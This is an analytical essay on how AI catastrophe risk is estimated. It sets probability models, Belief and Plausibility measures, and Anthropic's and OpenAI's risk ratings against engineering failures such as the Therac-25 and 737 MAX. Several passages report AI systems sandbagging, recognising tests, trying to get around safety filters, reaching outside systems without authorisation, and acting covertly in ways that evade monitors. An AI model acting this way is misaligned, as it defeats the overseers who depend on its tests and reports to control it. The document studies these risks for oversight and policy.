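Even wide probability ranges can make assessors seem to know more than they do. Suppose they multiply three probabilities, putting the first between 10% and 100% and the other two between 1% and 10%. Multiplying these three tenfold ranges gives a thousandfold range, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. The extremes are unlikely if the errors in the three estimates are unrelated, but an assessor who underestimates the AI system's ability may well underestimate all three probabilities.

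Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors compare their analysis with test results to keep the estimates tied to evidence. For example, the analysis may identify several paths a system could take to private data, and tests then show which of them work. The results can correct the ratings of paths that somebody has thought of. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend an ample safety margin for dangers that nobody has thought of, and they say that no current method can guarantee safety.

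### Where the engineering errors could recur

Both groups present nuclear power and aviation as examples to learn from. Murray and colleagues hope that AI risk modelling will improve over decades, as those industries did, partly by learning from failures. They cite Leveson in support, although she argues against assigning probabilities to design flaws. They also mention the FAA's one-in-a-billion limit as a model for AI thresholds, although the FAA does not assign a rate to software errors. The more specific comparisons below, with the Therac-25, the 787 and the 737 MAX, are inferences.

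AECL left programming errors out of the Therac-25's fault tree, and the SaferAI modellers similarly leave out any path to success that they have not listed. Modellers usually allow for such paths with a "leak" term, a small extra probability that the harm happens by some other route, but Murray and colleagues say they set it to zero for simplicity. Omitting a path that adds 1 percentage point hardly matters for an attack with an 8% chance of success, but an omitted path with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would be almost the entire risk of a catastrophe estimated at 1 in a million. The list of paths would therefore have to be much more complete for rare catastrophes than for the ransomware scenario.

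Assuming independence can make a risk estimate too high or too low. If an attacker has several alternative routes, the methodology calculates the chance that at least one works as if they were independent, so two routes with a 50% chance each give 75%. If both depend on the same weakness, the true figure could be as low as 50%, so here the assumption overstates the danger.

The ransomware model leaves out the AI developer's safeguards and gives criminals full access to the system, because even the best safeguards could be defeated. Murray and colleagues suggest later adding a probability that criminals get past them. Assuming that safeguards fail independently would understate the risk. If 1% of dangerous requests get past a system's training and 1% get past a separate filter, 1 in 10,000 would get past both if the failures were independent. If half of the requests that get past the training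 also get past the filter, the figure is 1 in 200. Unlike hardware that fails at random, attackers also keep trying until they find a request that works.

Boeing's estimate for the 787 battery depended on industrial use being similar to flight. The modellers make a similar judgement when they link benchmark results to real attacks, and they acknowledge that this link is weak in places. Several of the nine scenarios involve manipulating people, which neither benchmark tests. AI systems also do not always solve the tasks in the assumed order of difficulty, so a score does not correspond exactly to one level of ability. The estimates could be too high, because real networks have defenders that a puzzle lacks, or too low, because criminals can spend far longer on a target than a test allows.

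The FAA assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond properly to MCAS. The ransomware model's assumption about people is less obvious. Its estimate of a 50% chance of running malicious code rests partly on a judgement that a small company's security staff will often fail to respond to an alert in time. The model has no separate term for how defenders react as AI makes attacks more frequent, though they might install better tools or miss more alerts because they receive so many.

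A similar problem could arise with people who supervise AI directly. If a person who approves an AI system's actions catches 99% of the harmful ones in a short trial, an analyst might use that rate in a model. But the person may catch far fewer after approving hundreds of harmless actions in a row, or when the system gives a convincing reason for a harmful one.

The final range covers only uncertainty about the quantities in the model. Murray and colleagues say that the experts' ranges apply "within the bounds of the model". A claim of 90% confidence that annual damage will exceed some amount is therefore conditional on the model being right. The formula of Ord and colleagues is meant to account for the chance that it is wrong.

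The ranges also describe uncertainty about an average, and people are bad at accounting for rare disasters when they estimate an average. If 99 attacks cost $100,000 each and the hundredth costs $100 million, the average is about $1.1 million, eleven times the cost of a typical attack. Murray and colleagues expect their method to underestimate total risk in such cases, and recommend modelling the extremes separately.

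### How AI differs from engineered hardware

An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers, find a failure rate for each and combine the rates. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can yet do this with a modern AI system, because its behaviour comes from training instead of a specification and its internal workings are largely opaque. The lack of a specification rules out errors in written requirements, but it also leaves reviewers without a document in which they might have found a mistake.

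Flaws in a trained AI system resemble design flaws in that every copy has the same tendencies and shows them under the same conditions. Wisakanto and colleagues add that an AI system can find new ways to fail, for example by meeting its stated objective in a way that nobody intended. They compare the analyst's task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Most AI systems are changed by developers, through retraining or a new version, rather than changing themselves, but either kind of change can make an old estimate outdated.

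According to the SaferAI report, the best-known model of May 2024 solved 12.5% of Cybench, and one released the following year solved 55%. An expert study of a single scenario takes weeks or months, so Murray and colleagues tie the estimates to benchmark tasks rather than to a particular system. When a new system appears, an analyst can find the hardest task it solves and look up the estimate without consulting the experts again. This works as long as the benchmark has unsolved tasks and the criminals' methods stay the same. One well-known gang, Cl0p, has already shifted from encrypting files to mostly just stealing them.

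An AI system, unlike a radiotherapy machine, might perform differently because someone is testing it. It could perform below its ability, which is known as sandbagging, or testers might not find the prompts that bring out its full ability. Murray and colleagues warn that underestimating the system's ability in either way would make every scenario too optimistic at once. They expect the probability of such an underestimate to matter more than any other quantity in the models once analysts include it. Adding more scenarios would not help, because they all rely on the same test results.

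In other respects AI is easier to measure than any of the four machines. A developer can copy a system exactly and run it thousands of times at little cost. To support its figure of 1 in 100,000, NASA would have needed 300,000 failure-free flights, which it could never have flown. Running that many trials of an AI system might take only days. Investigators who have a saved copy of the system and a log of its inputs can repeat the same situation as many times as they like and measure how often the system goes wrong.

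A clean trial record applies only to situations like those in the trials. If people use the system a million times a day, even a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 means ten failures a day. Someone looking for a request that causes harm will also find one much more often than the average user.

Repeated trials can also give a precise answer to a narrow question. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites an analysis in which AI models advocated the use of tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. This measured rate does not show how a real crisis would develop or how far leaders would defer to the advice.

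### The case for and against multiplying steps

Supporters of these models mostly argue, as Apostolakis does, that numbers make a claim checkable. If a model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and the damage stays the same, something in the model is wrong, whereas a prediction of a "significant" increase can be defended after almost any outcome. Published estimates also let experts find exactly which quantity they disagree about.

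The ransomware scenario shows how numerical estimates let outsiders find discrepancies that they could not find if the report had only called the threat "moderate". At the central estimates, a group makes 200 attempts a year, succeeds technically in 20 and collects six ransoms, worth $600,000 in total. But the modellers think that such a group may cost $100,000 a month to run, so it would recover only half its costs. When estimating the number of attempts, they also assumed that a group needs about 12 ransoms a year to keep going. At least one of these figures is probably too low. A survey they cite gives an average ransom of $330,000 for companies of this size, which would make the business profitable.

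One objection to these models is that nobody can list all the possible outcomes. The SaferAI modellers largely concede this for new kinds of attack. They chose scenarios partly because similar attacks had been common, and they say that a threat nobody has imagined would need a different approach. They argue that new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That argument is reasonable for ransomware, which has a long record, but much weaker for loss of control over AI, where every scenario is new because the event has never happened.

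Murray and colleagues themselves raise another objection, that experts may do better if asked about the outcome directly. An expert asked whether a state could break into a network can draw on everything they know about past break-ins, including methods they would not think to list. If analysts split the question into narrow steps, they will miss some of those methods. Each expert may also imagine a different attack, so that the combined steps describe an attack that could not happen.

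Multiplication also compounds small errors. If experts put each of the eight steps in the table 10% too low, the product will be less than half the true value, much as cautious failure rates could make the moon landings look hopeless. Lohn describes a study in which people worried about AI gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics tended to doubt that such arguments were useful, so their disagreement was partly about method.

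Unlike a single overall estimate, an estimate split into steps shows which step stops most attacks and where a defence would help most, and each step can be matched to a test. The methodology therefore recommends that analysts stop splitting a step when data exist for the whole step but not for its parts. Analysts could also ask for a separate overall estimate and compare it with the product of the step estimates. A large difference would be a good reason to look for a missing path or a step that everyone had misjudged, though it would not show which estimate was wrong.

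### Belief and plausibility

Lohn, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks probability is often the wrong measure for AI catastrophes. People who worry about AI often ask each other for their "p(doom)", the probability that it will destroy humanity or cause a comparable disaster. Lohn objects that this number mixes two kinds of uncertainty, randomness and ignorance. He accepts that probabilities often work for ordinary cyberattacks, which are common enough to count, so his criticism applies much less to the ransomware model than to estimates of human extinction.

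He explains the difference with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You have seen a star on one of the six sides, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. You can rule out only the two blank sides, so its Plausibility is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability is 1/3. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 reflects your ignorance of the hidden sides, which the single figure of 1/3 doesn't show.

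An expert on AI can likewise divide their view into certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I), which add up to 1. Then

Belief = C, Plausibility = C + I, and probability = C ÷ (C + N).

In one study that Lohn cites, a sceptical group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25. He shows that the two groups could in principle have had the same evidence for a catastrophe:

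| Group | C | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.25 | 0.9985 |

In this example, the groups agree on the case for a catastrophe and disagree only about the strength of the case against it. Nobody asked the real groups for these figures, and Lohn thinks their stated reasons suggest different levels of Belief. But the example shows why he wants policymakers to ask not only how probable a catastrophe is, but also how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

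The same questions would have been useful for the Therac-25. In 1983 AECL had little evidence that its software would select the wrong mode, and not much more that it wouldn't. Belief would have been near zero and Plausibility near one, showing the uncertainty that a probability of 4 in a billion left out.

Combining several experts is harder. Suppose that one is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another 20%. If each is ignorant about the rest, and they have independent evidence, their combined Belief is

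1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32,

with a Plausibility of 1. If each is instead certain that there will otherwise be no catastrophe, one standard rule gives a Belief of 0.042 and another gives 0.03. The second rule counts the conflict between the experts as ignorance, so its Plausibility is 0.32, while under the first it is also 0.042. Analysts would have to find out what the experts meant by their answers, and whether they had read the same evidence, before choosing a rule. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange and widely different results.

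Lohn also admits that people have had more practice estimating probabilities, and that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to put numbers on something unknowable. Almost any poorly understood danger has a Plausibility close to one. He expects such alarming figures to encourage stronger action, but a government with limited money cannot use them to decide which of twenty plausible disasters to prepare for first.

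## How AI developers rate the likelihood of harm from their models

AI developers do not publish Lohn's measures with their models and seldom give a probability. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the risk in words such as "very low". OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, mainly asks whether a model has reached a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Neither method requires anyone to invent a failure rate, but a word or a threshold is harder than a probability to compare with what happens later.

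### What "very low" refers to

With each new model, Anthropic publishes a system card, which describes its tests of the model's abilities and safety. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, rated the overall alignment risk "very low". This rating covers only the chance that Anthropic's models substantially enable significantly harmful outcomes through misaligned actions, which are roughly actions that a fully informed person would find unethical or clearly objectionable. In the scenario that most concerns Anthropic, an organisation relies heavily on a model and gives it access to sensitive assets. The model then acts on its own, hides what it is doing, and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

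The rating leaves out much else that could go wrong. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi points out that the scenario excludes careless code and honest mistakes. In an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also excluded harm in which people's bad intentions play a central role. It rates the danger of chemical and biological weapons separately. A model could therefore cause expensive damage through incompetence, or help a criminal cause it, without making the "very low" rating wrong.

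Anthropic's explanation of the rating gives no probability for "very low" and no period over which the risk applies, so a reader cannot tell whether it means 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. The FAA sets a numerical limit for "extremely remote", and even NASA had a table that defined "remote" as 1 in 100,000.

The rating is mostly a comparison with earlier models. Anthropic's wording goes back to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), and the later entries in the table come from the company's risk reports and system cards.

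| Date | Models | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
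| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an internal model | Low |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |

In April, Anthropic judged that the risk had risen but kept its main rating at "very low". If that rating covered every probability below 1 in 1,000 (a limit invented for illustration), the risk could grow a hundredfold, from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 2,000, without changing the rating.

These risk ratings are also easy to mix up. The summary of the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 originally gave the alignment risk as "low", while the detailed section gave it as "very low". Until Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary on 25 June, readers could not tell which rating was wrong, because neither came with a figure.

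### The evidence for the Opus 5 rating

Anthropic largely carried the Opus 5 rating over from earlier models. It reasoned that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and its tendencies were no more worrying, so it did not add to the risk Anthropic had assessed for Mythos Preview in April. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in a similar way, by concentrating on what had changed. This approach saves a lot of work, but any mistake in the original assessment carries over.

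Some of the new evidence came from monitoring Opus 5 during training, when Anthropic found nothing more worrying than before. In two sets of tests of how well a model can carry out a hidden task without being detected, Opus 5 did better than some recent models but worse than Mythos Preview. Anthropic also monitored its own staff's use of the model. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, Opus 5 tried to get around a restriction, such as a safety filter, or to use a service illegitimately.

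That last figure is a measured frequency, which none of the four machines' makers had for their design flaws. It means at most 100 such attempts per million responses. Anthropic did not treat the attempts as a sign of significant risk because it judged that the model was trying to finish a user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. The frequency alone can't confirm that judgment, so the rating depends on Anthropic's interpretation of why the model made the attempts.

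Opus 5 also sometimes recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic used its own code and real working sessions to make the tests more realistic. It considers it unlikely that this awareness significantly undermined its conclusions. Thezvi replies that such awareness would undermine the tests much more if a model really were dangerous.

In an invented example, an assessor thinks before testing that there is a 1% chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model passes the test 99% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 5% of the time, a pass lowers the assessor's estimate to about 0.05%. If a dangerous model would recognise the test and pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 0.9%. The value of a pass as evidence therefore depends on how often a dangerous model would pass, which nobody has measured.

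### The incidents of mid-2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in July and August 2026, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute each disclosed that Claude models had reached real outside systems without authorisation during testing. OpenAI made a similar disclosure about one of its unreleased models, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

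These events do not refute Anthropic's "very low" rating, because it concerned actions that could contribute to a catastrophe, and nobody has reported harm on that scale. The testers had also deliberately switched off the Claude models' safeguards against hacking. By contrast, Boeing's estimate for the 787 battery concerned the same event that later happened twice.

The incidents are still evidence about an assumption behind the rating. Anthropic argues that its monitoring would probably have revealed any serious misalignment in its models. Thezvi objects that Anthropic did not notice its own incidents when they happened and found them only in a later review prompted by the events at OpenAI.

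That review covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, or about 1 in 47,000. With so few events, the 95% confidence interval is about 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 16,000. Even that range is hard to interpret. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which models, dates and kinds of test the runs covered, or whether it could confirm there were no other incidents.

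Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August and raised the rating to "low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, gives the same rating and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosures. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

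It is reasonable to raise a rating for this reason, as the formula of Ord and colleagues shows. Suppose an assessor puts the risk at 1 in 100,000 if the monitoring works and 1 in 100 if it doesn't (again, invented figures). With 95% confidence in the monitoring, the formula gives an overall risk of about 1 in 2,000. If confidence falls to 80%, the risk rises to about 1 in 500, although the model is the same. Anthropic's change of rating may reflect a calculation like this, but without figures outsiders cannot check whether one step up was enough.

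In the same August report, Anthropic downgraded another verdict, which it had reached in February, because a safeguard had not been working as it believed. The Next Web reports that for eleven months Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without its biological weapons filters. Anthropic counts such filters among the protections that keep this risk low, and testing the model's abilities could not have revealed that they were missing.

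### The August argument, claim by claim

The August report contains a much more explicit argument than the system cards. As thezvi summarises it, Anthropic defines risk as the total expected harm of a catastrophic kind from its models' misaligned behaviour, after allowing for the harm that people prevent. For each kind of misalignment,

risk = Pr(it occurs) × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nobody prevents.

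This has the same form as the FAA's TARAM calculation, but Anthropic expresses the terms in words instead of numbers. It applies them to misalignment it has already observed and to unknown misalignment that appears either across most situations ("pervasive") or only in particular ones ("context-dependent"). The table lists seven of Anthropic's eight main claims, each with thezvi's response.

| Anthropic's claim | Thezvi's response |
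|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly | Probably true for now, but the evidence comes from tests |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Accepts it for catastrophic harm |
| 3. Severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is very unlikely | Agrees, but finds some of the arguments weak |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, context-dependent misalignment is low | Probably true, but weakly supported |
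| 5. People would probably prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Sceptical |
| 6. People would be somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown, pervasive misalignment | Disagrees, because nobody would have detected it |
| 7. The list of dangers considered is sufficient | Disagrees |

Several of these claims depend on the first, so they are not independent safeguards. Anthropic concedes that if its models could act covertly after all, many of its other conclusions would also fail. The evidence for the first claim weakened in September, when Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at completing hidden tasks undetected and at controlling what appears in their written reasoning. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

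The seventh claim is about completeness. Anthropic lists eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or running outside its developer's control. Thezvi thinks the list is useful but that the argument relies on it too heavily. A developer's success against eight dangers it prepared for is poor evidence about a ninth it did not foresee.

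The total risk is also hard to calculate from verbal ratings. The eighth claim is that the risk from misalignment deliberately built into a model is low. Thezvi points out that the total then cannot be "very low", since it cannot be smaller than one of its parts. Small risks can add up, too. If each of eight pathways had a risk of 1 in 2,000, the total would be about 1 in 250, and a reader could not tell from the verbal ratings whether that still counts as low.

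Anthropic's openness nevertheless made these objections possible. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Older safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and Feakins and colleagues think AI developers need to rethink how they make theirs. But even an imperfect safety case lets critics say which claim they reject, much as a stated probability does. Thezvi also thought better of Anthropic after reading the report, partly because the company disclosed mistakes it could have kept quiet.

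### What METR said about the ratings

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments. Its conclusions differed because the reviews covered different risks. According to FoxxeLabs' *Major Safety Issues Found in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 Following Independent Review*, a secondary account, METR agreed in March 2026 that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", although it thought several of the supporting claims needed stronger analysis and experiments.

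In May, METR (2026) published a more critical review. It examined the part of Anthropic's February report about models that automate research. Such models could upset international security if they made progress very fast in a field such as weapons development. Anthropic had rated that risk "very low" too. METR, which had seen some unpublished material, concluded that the report did not adequately support the rating, partly because the argument lacked rigour. After Anthropic proposed changes, METR reviewed the section again and reached the same conclusion.

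METR's finding was about the argument, so the risk itself could still have been very low. By September, Anthropic rated the risk "low". Its system card for Mythos 5.1 reports that METR's tests of that model were consistent with the new rating.

Anthropic's current policy requires it to publish a risk report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to ask for an outside review of the August report but did not, thezvi notes.

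Nobody can check the main rating against a record of accidents. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a post on an earlier model, thezvi argues that the absence of a disaster so far is only modest evidence of low risk, because the models keep becoming more capable. The zero-failure bound supports his argument. Ten releases without a catastrophe would rule out, at 95% confidence, only a risk above about 26% per release, and even that assumes all ten carried the same risk.

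### Thresholds in place of probabilities

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts models by what they can do. In cybersecurity, the two most serious levels are "High" and "Critical", and a model that reaches either needs stronger safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level, Reuters reported. On 1 September, OpenAI classed the model as Critical.

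"Cannot rule out" is closer to what Lohn calls Plausibility, because it describes how weak the evidence against the danger is. It is not an estimate of how likely the model is to have the ability, let alone how likely somebody is to be harmed. Its clear advantage as a basis for action is that OpenAI could restrict work on the model without first agreeing on a probability. eWeek reports that the company paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it strengthened its safeguards.

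Anthropic uses thresholds too. It had difficulty telling whether Opus 5 could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, so it applied the safeguards as if the model could. In both cases the developer was unsure and chose the more cautious option, whereas Boeing kept the lower rating for MCAS after a simulator test gave it reason to doubt that rating.

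However, a threshold has the same weakness as a severity class, because a developer that wrongly places a model below it will skip the closer study. The evidence that a model is below the threshold is therefore especially important, and some of that evidence was limited for Opus 5.

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons. On Anthropic's automated tests, Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5, and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic nevertheless judged Opus 5 the weaker model and below the threshold, partly because of a small experiment in which models had a day to plan and carry out a protein-design project. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs in its one run. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one run and none in another. If the two models were equally good and exactly one of the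 three runs succeeded, there would be a one-in-three chance that it was the Mythos 5 run.

Another threshold concerns AI research. Opus 5 would cross it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerated the company's progress. Anthropic once used a set of research tasks to show that a model was below this threshold, but Opus 5 exceeded the human performance thresholds on all but two of them. One task was to make a piece of software run faster. Anthropic equated a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of human work, and Opus 5 achieved a speedup of almost 450-fold.

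Anthropic therefore no longer uses these tasks to rule out the danger. It relies mainly on its staff's judgment, from experience, that Opus 5 is not close to replacing them, and on internal measures that it only partly publishes. The staff may well be right, since they use the model every day, but outsiders now have less evidence to check than they did when the tests were still difficult.

Developers can also change the thresholds. Thezvi notes that Anthropic has narrowed its threshold for new biological weapons to cover only a model's ability to replace scarce experts, which leaves out other ways a model might help. He expects any leading developer to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Developers should be able to correct badly drawn thresholds, but when they change one just as a model is about to cross it, it is hard to tell whether they are correcting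 a mistake or making an excuse.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since 1 January 2026, according to TensorFeed. It requires large developers to publish how they set and assess capability thresholds, and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. Part of the law's definition of catastrophic risk is that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law does not set a maximum probability for such an incident.

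The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers who sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. But they can give these estimates in words or figures, so a rating such as "low" can be enough if the developer supports it.

Both companies have written separate documents to show how they comply. In its document, OpenAI uses "systemic risk" for the dangers covered by either set of rules. It applies the process to its released models and, in some cases, to models it uses internally that might get around human oversight. OpenAI still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation and says that some of its internal practices go further than the law requires (OpenAI, 2026).

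Neither California nor the EU code sets a numerical limit for AI developers like the FAA's. In September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs called for mandatory national rules in the United States based on models' capabilities (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Such rules would depend heavily on how well anyone can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.
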